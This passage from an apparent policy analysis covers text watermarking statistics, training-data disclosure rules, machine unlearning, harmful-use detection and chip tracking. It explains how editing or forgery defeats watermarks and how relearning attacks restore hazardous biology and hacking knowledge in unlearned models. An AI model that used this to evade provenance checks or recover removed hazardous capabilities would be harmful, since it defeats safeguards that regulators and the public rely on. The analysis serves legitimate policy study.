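The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simpler scheme than the ones these firms have deployed. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) describes a method by Kirchenbauer and colleagues that divides the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". Before the model writes each word, the software uses the key and the preceding text to draw up new lists, then makes the green words slightly more likely. Suppose each list contains half the vocabulary.

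In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 will be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or 7.07. If the watermark raises the share of green words to 60%, a marked text of the same length will have about 120. A detector that flags every text with at least 117 green words will then wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts and catch about 69% of marked ones.

Longer texts are easier to detect. In a text of n words with a green share of g, the number of green words is on average

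(2g − 1)√n

standard deviations above chance. With g at 60%, this is 2.8 for 200 words and 4 for 400 words. With a false positive rate of about 1%, the detector catches 38% of marked texts of 100 words and 95% of those of 400 words.

A more cautious provider could reduce the false positive rate for 200-word texts to about 0.1% by requiring 122 green words, but the detector would then catch only 41% of marked texts. The Act does not specify a threshold, so the provider must decide how many false accusations to accept in order to catch more marked texts.

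Now suppose that the green list for each word depends on the four words before it, and that an editor changes a quarter of the words at random. A word carries the signal only if it and the four words before it are all unchanged, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or 24%. The expected number of green words falls from 120 to about 105, which is less than one standard deviation above chance, and the detector catches only about 5% of such texts. The signal grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text would have to be about 18 times longer to provide as much evidence as before the editing.

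The designer could make the watermark more robust by having each list depend on fewer words. The table shows what would happen to the same 200-word text after the same amount of editing.

| Preceding words that determine each list | Share of the signal that survives | Expected green words | Chance of detection | Difficulty of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 115 | 42% | Lowest |
| One | 56% | 111 | 23% | Higher |
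| Four | 24% | 105 | 5% | Highest |

If the lists depend on no preceding words, the same words are green everywhere, and an outsider with enough marked text could notice which words appear unusually often and use them to forge the mark. Lists that depend on the four preceding words are much harder to reconstruct, but each edit also spoils the evidence from the next four words. Choosing how many words the lists depend on therefore involves Puccetti's conflict between robustness and reliability, which a better detector can reduce but can't easily remove.

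### Detection rates and what a flag means

OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's test results. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. OpenAI said the rates were "substantially lower" for subjects such as mathematics, where the model has less freedom in choosing words.

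Rijo reports that the detection rate was 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. This is higher than the 5% in the simplified example, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The rate depends on the length and subject of the passages and on which words change, so 17% may not hold for other edited text. The result does show that moderate rewriting can defeat a watermark that works well on untouched text.

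Here too, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common watermarked text is. At OpenAI's detection and false-positive rates for untouched passages of 200 tokens, 90% of flags are correct if one text in ten carries the watermark, but only 45% if one in a hundred does.

OpenAI said textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it tested, including SynthID for text, but gave no figures for the comparison. Anthropic's account of its watermark contains no detection rates, so outsiders cannot yet rank it against textGrain.

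Even a correct flag doesn't show that Claude wrote a text. Anthropic says its detector can estimate only how likely it is that Claude was involved. It can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited. If a person writes an article in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every English word. The absence of a watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text either, since another company's model may have written it.

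This causes a problem with the Act's exception for standard editing. Stan (2026) objects in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the watermark can flag text that Claude has merely proofread, while an article written entirely by AI can appear without a visible label. The objection is correct in principle, but light proofreading is unlikely to trigger the detector. Anthropic points out that the watermark affects only the words Claude chooses, and a few corrected commas may leave too little to detect. Cases between proofreading and rewriting are harder. Puccetti notes that the Act does not define an "assistive purpose", so it is unclear how much Claude may change before the exception stops applying.

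### Why OpenAI waited until 2026

OpenAI had a text watermark more than two years before it announced textGrain. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the watermark in August 2024, the company confirmed that it existed and explained why it had not been released. According to The Decoder (2024), OpenAI said the detector worked well on paraphrased text but was "trivial" to get around with heavier changes such as translation. The company also feared the watermark would stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to improve their writing in a language that isn't their own.

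There were commercial reasons too. Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, quoted the newspaper's account of surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But 69% of ChatGPT users expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Willison concluded that a firm acting alone would lose customers and still not stop determined cheaters, because they could switch to another model.

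Article 50(2) weakens the commercial objection, because every rival that sells to the EU has the same duty. It does not address the technical objection, and OpenAI's results from 2026 suggest that the company was right to worry about it. Working methods existed before the duty applied, so the law may not deserve credit for the technology.

In response, OpenAI planned to start marking eligible ChatGPT text in the EU by default over the weeks after its announcement. Elsewhere, it lets businesses that build on its models turn the watermark on. Anthropic instead marks text from supported models worldwide, because it has no durable way to restrict the watermark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the supported models. By late 2026, the list included many models released before August, although some of the older ones do not carry the watermark reliably under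 all settings.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), but the duties in Article 50 are binding. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to Anthropic, the Code has about 190 signatories.

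If no single marking technique can meet all four requirements, the Code requires at least two layers of machine-readable marks, such as signed metadata and a watermark for an image. Freshfields explains that one layer is enough for a system inside a closed physical product that the provider controls, and for free-form text, because it can't carry metadata. Providers must watermark such text only if it is longer than 200 tokens.

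The second layer is therefore missing where the first is weakest. Puccetti recommends combining watermarks with metadata wherever the format allows, for example when a model produces a document rather than a chat message. Even then, a text that loses its signature but keeps its watermark is still open to malicious editing.

The 200-token threshold makes sense given the mathematics of detection, but detection is not yet dependable at that length. With 200 tokens, OpenAI's detector misses about one in five psychology passages and a larger share of mathematics passages. Because the Code sets no numerical measure of effectiveness, a signatory can apparently satisfy this part of it by applying a recognised kind of watermark and supplying a detector, even if the detector misses much of the text. For text, the Code therefore shifts the duty some way from achieving an outcome towards following a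 process.

The Code also became less demanding as it developed. The first draft, from December 2025, required providers to keep internal logs and fingerprints of their output "where necessary", but the final version makes both optional. A log lets the provider compare a suspicious text with what its system produced. The final version is stricter about interoperability, however, and requires providers to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027.

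Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are harder to watermark. A provider that runs its own model controls how the software picks each word, but it loses that control once other people run the model on their own computers or retrain it. Puccetti's list of widely used chat models includes several open-weight models, among them models from Mistral and DeepSeek. The watermarks at Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore weak evidence that the makers of open models can comply.

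### Who can check a text

On 2 December 2026, the day the grace period ended, the news site EUobserver reported that large technology firms were struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Aaronson told the reporter he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

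Anthropic and OpenAI have detectors but restrict access to them. Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups, and to some business customers that must check their own output. OpenAI lets approved researchers and expert organisations apply for access. It has kept the tool off the public web because it could miss watermarks or give false positives. Both companies let anyone check the signed metadata in supported files.

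The Code requires providers to make a detection solution available, in principle free of charge, but PLMJ reports that it limits access to less reliable tools to specialists, and gives the detection of watermarks in free-form text as an example. On that reading, the lack of a public text detector is not a breach. The drafters seem to have accepted that a tool with these error rates could do harm if untrained people used it, which was also one of OpenAI's concerns in 2024.

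Secrecy is another reason. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, explains that laboratories tightly control their detectors and keys. If a company published its key, anyone could check for the watermark, but anyone could also forge it. A public website could keep the key secret, but unlimited queries would still help people defeat the watermark.

Restricted access makes interoperability harder. Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT. Puccetti found that no method could meet the interoperability requirement without an agreement among providers and with regulators. One proposal in the study is a central verifier run by a trusted authority. It would check for signed metadata and, if there was none, send the text to every participating provider's detector.

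Checking a text with every provider's detector raises the chance of a false positive. If 20 detectors each have a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, an unmarked text has an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged by at least one. To keep the combined rate at about 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%. In the simplified example, a detector would then have to require 124 green words instead of 117, and it would catch 31% of marked 200-word texts instead of 69%.

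The Code allows solutions that avoid this. Providers may embed a publicly readable signpost that indicates which detector to use, set up a common access method that routes each query to the relevant detector, run a shared detector, or choose another solution that works comparably well. However, a signpost in plain text would have to survive copying and editing, so it would face much the same difficulties as the watermark.

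### California and China

California and China also require providers to mark AI-generated content, but neither requires a statistical watermark in text. California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, the same week as the European duty. Large providers must embed hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and offer the public a free tool for detecting them. The Act does not cover text, for which detection works less well.

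China's labelling measures have applied since September 2025 and cover text. They require services to put visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in file metadata. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. Providers can meet these requirements with existing technology, but anyone can remove a visible label from a text by copying the text without it.

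## Tracing, cleaning and removing training data

While the rules on marking apply to a model's output, other rules apply to its training data. A firm may have to say where the data came from, ensure that they are good enough, or remove particular items from a model that has already learned from them. These requirements are easy to confuse. A hospital might know the origin of every scan in its archive even though doctors labelled some of them wrongly, and neither tracing the scans nor correcting the labels would help it remove one patient's data from a trained model.

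### What developers must publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template and explains that the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

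Providers must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of a given type, such as text or images. If they collected web pages themselves, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though small firms may list fewer. For data licensed from rights holders, providers need only state that they have such licences and for what type of content. They report the total amount of data in ranges so broad that the middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for settling for ranges instead of the precise figures the think tank had proposed.

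The template does not require providers to list individual works. If a provider crawled 10 million domains, its list would include one million of them and omit the rest, probably including most illustrators' personal sites. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rights holders who ask about an unlisted domain. Since August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to fine providers that don't comply. The office checks the summary but not whether a provider used a particular work.

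California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. It requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the kinds and scale of data, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*). The law makes no exception for trade secrets.

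### What a web crawl loses

Web data starts out well documented, because a crawler, the program that collects web pages, can store each page's address, the date and the full code. Other software then extracts the main text and discards menus and footers, where licence notices often appear. Next, the developer removes duplicates and may keep a copy rather than the original. The developer then mixes the result with datasets that other people compiled in much the same way.

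A developer that keeps each document's web address with its text can later count how much text came from each domain. If it kept only the text, it can still search for a particular book or article. It can also look up the addresses of pages it took from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, if it knows which dated versions of the archive it used.

Ownership is much harder to reconstruct. A web address shows only where the crawler found a copy, so if somebody reposted an illustrator's drawing on a forum, the records point to the forum. The licence terms that applied on the day of collection may since have changed or disappeared. Even if the finished model can reproduce a poem, it contains no record of which copy it learned the poem from.

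The law firm Goodwin (2025) called compiling comprehensive dataset documentation one of the main difficulties with AB 2013. That is a fair complaint about older systems. The European Commission's template lets providers of models marketed before August 2025 declare and justify gaps in their information. It has no equivalent general allowance for newer models, whose developers could have kept records from the start.

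### Copyright opt-outs

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs. A 2019 EU directive lets firms copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the rights holder has opted out. In November 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the Court of Justice that this exception covers training language models. The Court need not follow the advice, but if it does, opting out will be rights holders' main way to keep their work out of training data.

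Website owners usually opt out with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages named crawlers should avoid. Anthropic tells owners who want to exclude its crawler to add two lines to this file for every subdomain. A crawler can easily obey these lines. But they apply only to the owner's website, so they don't protect copies of a work posted elsewhere, such as on a forum. They also can't undo any collection that took place before the owner added them.

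Owners also need to know each crawler's name. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories to publishing this information. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that opt-outs will work only if they are standardised and machine-readable. A common format would make clear what an owner meant, but it wouldn't solve the technical problem that a signal attached to a website can't follow a work to other websites.

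### What firms have disclosed

In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no EU summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Many more firms have since published one. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 80 summaries and 46 more models that seem to need one but lack it.

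xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) follows the headings of the template, but several of its answers are much less specific than the template requires.

| Information required by the EU template | xAI's answer for Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Names of large public datasets, with links | Text, images, audio and video "from publicly available sources from the Internet" |
| Top 10% of crawled domains | Types of site, such as research repositories, patent databases and community sites |
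| Name of the crawler | "xAI Web Crawler" |
| Period of crawling | January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Measures for respecting opt-outs | A statement that xAI respects them, with users of the social network X as the only example |

Listing the domains would take little engineering, because a firm whose crawler records addresses can rank them by volume and publish the ranking as a downloadable file. xAI left them out, but the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't give the version, which would have let outsiders look up the pages.

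Apertus, a family of language models from the Swiss AI Initiative, shows that a developer can do better. Its summary scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, the highest of the five documents that Blankvoort and colleagues assessed. The comparison slightly favors Apertus because the assessors treated the usefulness of its section on crawling as not applicable. This suggests that its developers relied on datasets that others had compiled. The assessors also scored optional questions as if they were mandatory, so a low score does not by itself show a breach of the Act.

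California's law has produced even shorter documents. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few short paragraphs long. In it, OpenAI gives the scale as "trillions of tokens", acknowledges that some data may be under copyright, and says collection began around 2018. It describes its sources only in general terms, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Goodwin (2026) found Anthropic's disclosure more structured, but neither company identified a specific dataset. These disclosures might still be lawful, since a "high-level summary" can be very general.

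The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued California in December 2025, calling AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that the law took its property without compensation, compelled it to speak, and was unconstitutionally vague about how to comply. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) explains that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region,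 heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The vagueness claim is the closest to an argument that compliance is infeasible. The trade secrets claim implies that xAI has the information, since a firm can't disclose secrets it doesn't know. Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would reveal much of value, because a developer can disclose that it filters its data without describing an original filtering method, but concedes that confidential disclosure to regulators might satisfy some of the public interest.

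Besides competition, the risk of lawsuits gives developers a reason to withhold a list of domains, which would show potential plaintiffs where to look. The AI Accountability Lab found that the EU summaries mentioned none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

### Data "free of errors and complete"

A firm that knows where its data came from can still have errors or gaps in it. The Commission's 2021 draft of Article 10 required the data behind high-risk systems to be error-free and complete, without qualification. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, inserted "to the best extent possible" before these two requirements. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 required data to be "appropriately vetted for errors" and "as complete as possible in view of the intended purpose".

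The final text of 2024 draws on both. It requires data sets to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's purpose. Parliament's wording on errors was close to a duty to follow a process, since a provider can vet data without finding every mistake. The final text keeps the required outcome but limits it to what is feasible. Marino cited two works for the view that error removal is arguably unattainable, but they date from 2021 and 2022 and so concern earlier drafts.

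Checking every loan record against a document is expensive, but a sample costs much less. If clerks check 300 randomly chosen records and find no mistakes, the lender can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its records are wrong, because a file with a 1% error rate would pass this check only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). In a file of a million records, that could still mean almost 10,000 errors. Checking 3,000 records without finding a mistake would lower the limit to 0.1%. The Act doesn't specify how many records to check.

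The method fails if the clerks have nothing to check against. For example, a hiring system might learn from records that label past employees as good or bad, and no document can prove that such a label is right. The method also fails in the closed-box cases that Marino described, but there it fails because suppliers keep their data secret, and a supplier could usually let the provider inspect a sample.

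The completeness requirement is also easier to meet when completeness is judged against the system's purpose. Training data for a system that scores Danish borrowers' credit need not cover Portuguese borrowers. But it does need enough cases of each kind of Danish borrower, and the Act doesn't say how many is enough for that either.

### Erasing a person from a model

Article 17 of the GDPR entitles people to have their personal data erased in several situations, for example if they withdraw the consent on which a firm relied, or if the firm used the data unlawfully. A firm can delete a person's record from a database, but a model has no such record. During training, software repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicted each token, and slightly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A sentence about one person changes many of these numbers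 a little, as does every other sentence, yet the model may still be able to reproduce the sentence about that person.

Regulators have disagreed about whether such a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store any, a view that would limit the right to erasure to the training files and the outputs. The European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the EU's national privacy authorities, took a stricter view that December. It considered a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining people's data from it was insignificant.

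If erasure does extend to the model, a developer has three main options. The most reliable is exact retraining, in which the developer deletes the person's data from the stored training set, resets the weights to random values, and repeats the entire training process without that data. This is technically straightforward if the developer can find every copy, but doing it for each request would be extremely expensive. However, developers regularly train new models anyway, and leaving the data out of the next one adds little expense beyond the search.

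Sharded retraining reduces the computation needed to remove data, because the developer prepares for deletions before training. The developer splits the data into, for example, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, such as by majority vote. If a person's data are all in one shard, the developer needs to retrain only that shard's model. Retraining is faster still if the developer saves copies of each model during training and restarts from the last copy saved before the model was trained on that person's data.

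The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If they fall on shards at random, 20 requests affect about 13 of the 20 models on average, and 100 affect nearly all. A well-known person's data would be in every shard, so a single request could affect every model. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap for language models because they need enormous amounts of text.

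Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model. The developer assembles a "forget set" of material to remove and a "retain set" of material that the model should still handle well. In one common version, it then continues training to find weights θ that minimise

L_retain(θ) − λ L_forget(θ),

where each L is the model's error on one of the sets and λ determines how much weight the developer gives to forgetting. Because of the minus sign, the adjustments increase the model's error on the forget set. The developer stops when the model fails questions about the unwanted material but still answers others well. This costs far less than retraining, but too much of it ruins the model.

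### Whether forgotten material comes back

A model may fail to answer a question even though its weights still encode the answer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, concluded that existing methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it. Researchers check for this with a relearning attack, in which they briefly train the model on some of the material it was meant to forget, or on related text, and see how much comes back. The strongest evidence comes from questions about facts that the new training did not include, because a model that can answer those again had not lost them.

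In September 2026 *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reported attacks on versions of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, that had undergone unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. One version had been treated with RMU, a well-known method that disrupts the model's internal representation of unwanted material. The attacks raised its accuracy on those subjects by 27 percentage points, and raised that of a version treated with a refined form of RMU by 30 points. Some other versions recovered little of the knowledge, but only because unlearning had already wrecked their general abilities.

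Some newer unlearning methods are harder to reverse by retraining. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps and 9 after 1,000. In another of the paper's relearning tests, a model treated with a rival method designed to resist such attacks recovered to a score of 58%. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested a model that handles images and text. Retraining it on a fifth of the forgotten visual data raised its accuracy on the forgotten material only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

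Other results from 2026 are mixed. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than older methods but fell short of full retraining. *BLADE* (2026) found that its own method and a strong competitor both became less effective after a single training pass through the forget set. That test is harsh because training on the whole forget set would teach the facts even to a model that had never seen them.

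Approximate unlearning has improved, but no method has been shown to match retraining reliably. Most of these experiments used small models, and several removed whole subjects instead of one person's data, so they are only indirect evidence of how well unlearning would erase a person's data from a leading chatbot. The attacks also require further training of the model, which ordinary users of a hosted chatbot cannot do, although anyone can do it to a model with open weights. For hosted models, unlearning may stop the data from appearing in answers without removing them from the weights.

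### What regulators accept instead

Privacy regulators have not insisted on retraining for every request. The European Data Protection Board lists output filters among the measures that can reduce the risk to individuals. The French authority, CNIL, accepts in its 2025 guidance that retraining may be disproportionate and allows firms to use robust filters instead. OpenAI similarly lets people ask it to remove "certain personal information from ChatGPT responses", but this offer does not cover removing the information from the model.

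A filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks the protected information. It leaves the weights unchanged, and the firm may have to keep the person's name so the filter can recognise it. CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data over a blacklist of people who have complained. Filters don't prevent false statements about people, and they give no protection once somebody runs an open-weight model without them.

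Regulators can also go further than filters by ordering a company to delete a whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The European Data Protection Board also says that authorities may order a firm to erase an unlawfully trained model. Deleting a model certainly removes a person's data from it, but it is a drastic response to a single request.

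Developers of hosted models could already comply with a rule between these extremes. A developer could delete the data from its stored files immediately, leave the data out of the next model's training, and filter the current model's answers until it withdraws that model. The main difficulty would be finding the data, which is much easier if the developer recorded where they came from.

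## Detecting harmful use

Some rules require firms to recognise when a person is using a product harmfully or is in danger while using it. This is harder than filtering outputs for something the firm has already identified, such as a person's name. California and New York require operators of companion chatbots to respond to users who express suicidal thoughts. EU legislators have argued since 2022 about searching private messages for child sexual abuse material. A bill in the US Congress would make exporters of advanced AI chips check that nobody has diverted them to a forbidden country. In each case the firm has to monitor people, nearly all of whom are doing nothing wrong, rather than a model that might deceive it.

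### Why rare cases defeat good detectors

Suppose 100 of a service's one million users are using it harmfully. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would be more accurate than OpenAI's watermark detector is on short passages. It would catch 99 harmful users but also flag 9,999 others, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

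Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely for each user. If the software checks every message separately, with a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

The firm can run a second check on the 10,098 flagged users. If this check has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, 98 real cases and 100 false ones remain, so about half the flags are right. But the mistakes are probably related, because if one program wrongly flags a song lyric, another may well do the same. If the second check clears only 80% of the false flags, about 2,000 false flags remain, and fewer than one flag in twenty is right. Human reviewers might do better, but at five minutes per user they would need about 840 hours, and they would be reading the private conversations of thousands of people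 who had given no cause for it.

The firm can also choose a milder response. The first detector wrongly flags 101 people for each real case it finds, so acting on its flags is worthwhile only if the good done in one real case outweighs the harm done to 101 other people. Showing a helpline number to people who don't need it takes a few seconds of their time, which is easy to defend. Using the same detector to send the police to all 10,098 addresses would be indefensible. A firm that only shows a helpline number can also set the detector to flag more readily, so that it misses fewer people.

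A firm can't promise to detect every case. If a detector catches each case with a probability of 99% and its misses are independent, it has a 37% chance of catching all of 100 cases and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of catching all of 1,000. The firm could be sure of missing nobody only by flagging every user. It can therefore comply today with a duty to have a protocol for responding to danger, but no detector would let it comply with a duty to recognise every case.

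### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot gives humanlike responses and can sustain a relationship with its user over many conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator "maintains a protocol" for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, and the operator must publish details of the protocol.

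New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires a protocol "to take reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" such expressions (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). The operator must refer the user to a crisis service "upon detection". The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

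Both laws are worded mainly as process duties, but they differ over what happens when the software misses someone at risk. In New York, the operator must make reasonable efforts to detect the danger and owes a referral only after detecting it. California's text makes the referral depend on what the user expresses, whether or not the software detects it. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An injured user could argue that a protocol that missed a plain statement of intent did not meet the law's requirements. The operator would answer that it had to maintain a protocol and did so. If a court accepted the user's argument and extended it to every indirect hint, the process duty would become a duty to catch every hint, which nobody could meet.

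It is also unclear what the software has to find. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that New York's law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm, or specify what a reasonable protocol must include beyond referring users to crisis services. "I won't be here next week" could be a warning of self-harm or a remark about a holiday. If two clinicians label the same conversations differently, a detector's error rate will depend on whose labels the developer uses.

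California requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but names no method and sets no maximum error rate. From July 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report of their protocols and the number of referrals they issued. The number of referrals won't show how accurate the detector is. In the example above, an operator that referred every flagged user once would report 10,098 referrals. The office could not tell from this that only 99 of those people were in danger, or that the detector had missed another who was.

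According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have made operators count the cases they detected and submit to regular independent audits. The count would have had the same weakness, but auditors could have looked for missed cases. They would have needed conversations written as tests as well as a random sample of real ones, because in the example only about one in 10,000 users is a real case. The enacted law requires neither the count nor the audits.

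The required response is nevertheless well suited to an imperfect detector, since the operator has to offer help rather than punish or report anyone.

### Private messages in the EU

Wrongly flagging content as child abuse material may lead a provider to report an innocent person to the authorities. The European Commission's proposed Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, which critics call Chat Control, originally included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages. Only the sender and the recipient can read these messages, so the provider can't scan them unless software on a user's device examines them.

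In November 2025 the EU Council dropped the explicit obligation to scan all private messages from its negotiating position. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) said the new position would still press services into scanning "voluntarily". By late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content altogether, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

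The EU allows providers to scan unencrypted messages but does not require it. In July 2026 it renewed this permission until 2028, as CNA reported in *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). The UK, by contrast, has a legal power to require accredited scanning technology.

The Council and the Parliament have not yet agreed on the permanent rules. The Council wants to let services scan all their users voluntarily, while the Parliament wants to require them to scan suspects (Meister, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, 2026). A sixth round of talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). The next round is due on 8 December. Negotiators still have to decide whether voluntary scanning may cover new material and grooming (an adult's attempts to win a child's trust in order to abuse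 them), and whether a judge must approve specific targets.

Both decisions affect how many flags will be wrong. To find known material, software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of images that people have already identified as abuse. To find unknown material, it has to assess what an image shows, and to find grooming, it has to infer a person's intentions from a conversation. A low error rate for known images is therefore no evidence that the other two kinds of detection work, so legislators need a separate error rate for each. Tsai quotes the campaigner Patrick Breyer as saying that the Parliament voted against the automated assessment of unknown material in March 2026, by a majority of one.

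Scanning only suspects raises the base rate. Suppose a judge approves scanning 1,000 people, of whom 100 are offenders. The detector from the earlier example would flag 99 offenders and 9 innocent people, so 92% of its flags would be right, compared with 1% when it scanned a million users. The improvement comes from the evidence that persuaded the judge. But this approach can't find offenders whom nobody suspects, which is the strongest argument for scanning everyone.

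### Exported AI chips

American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Smugglers get around them, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines what such policies assume about technology without demonstrating it. Export controls assume that officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect its diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. Ansari found that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

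The study rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". One of them, location tracking, is the best-known part of the Chip Security Act, now before Congress. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China.

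A slow reply proves much less, because an ordinary network delay could explain it. The method is also harder to use near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in under a millisecond to show that it was not in China.

Ansari classed software versions of this method as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. The study cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, costing less than $1 million over several years. Hardware versions that strongly resist tampering still need research and development.

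In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, said working prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100 chips.

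Later events support Foster's account. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require smaller, specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The tool relies on data from the servers and on communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

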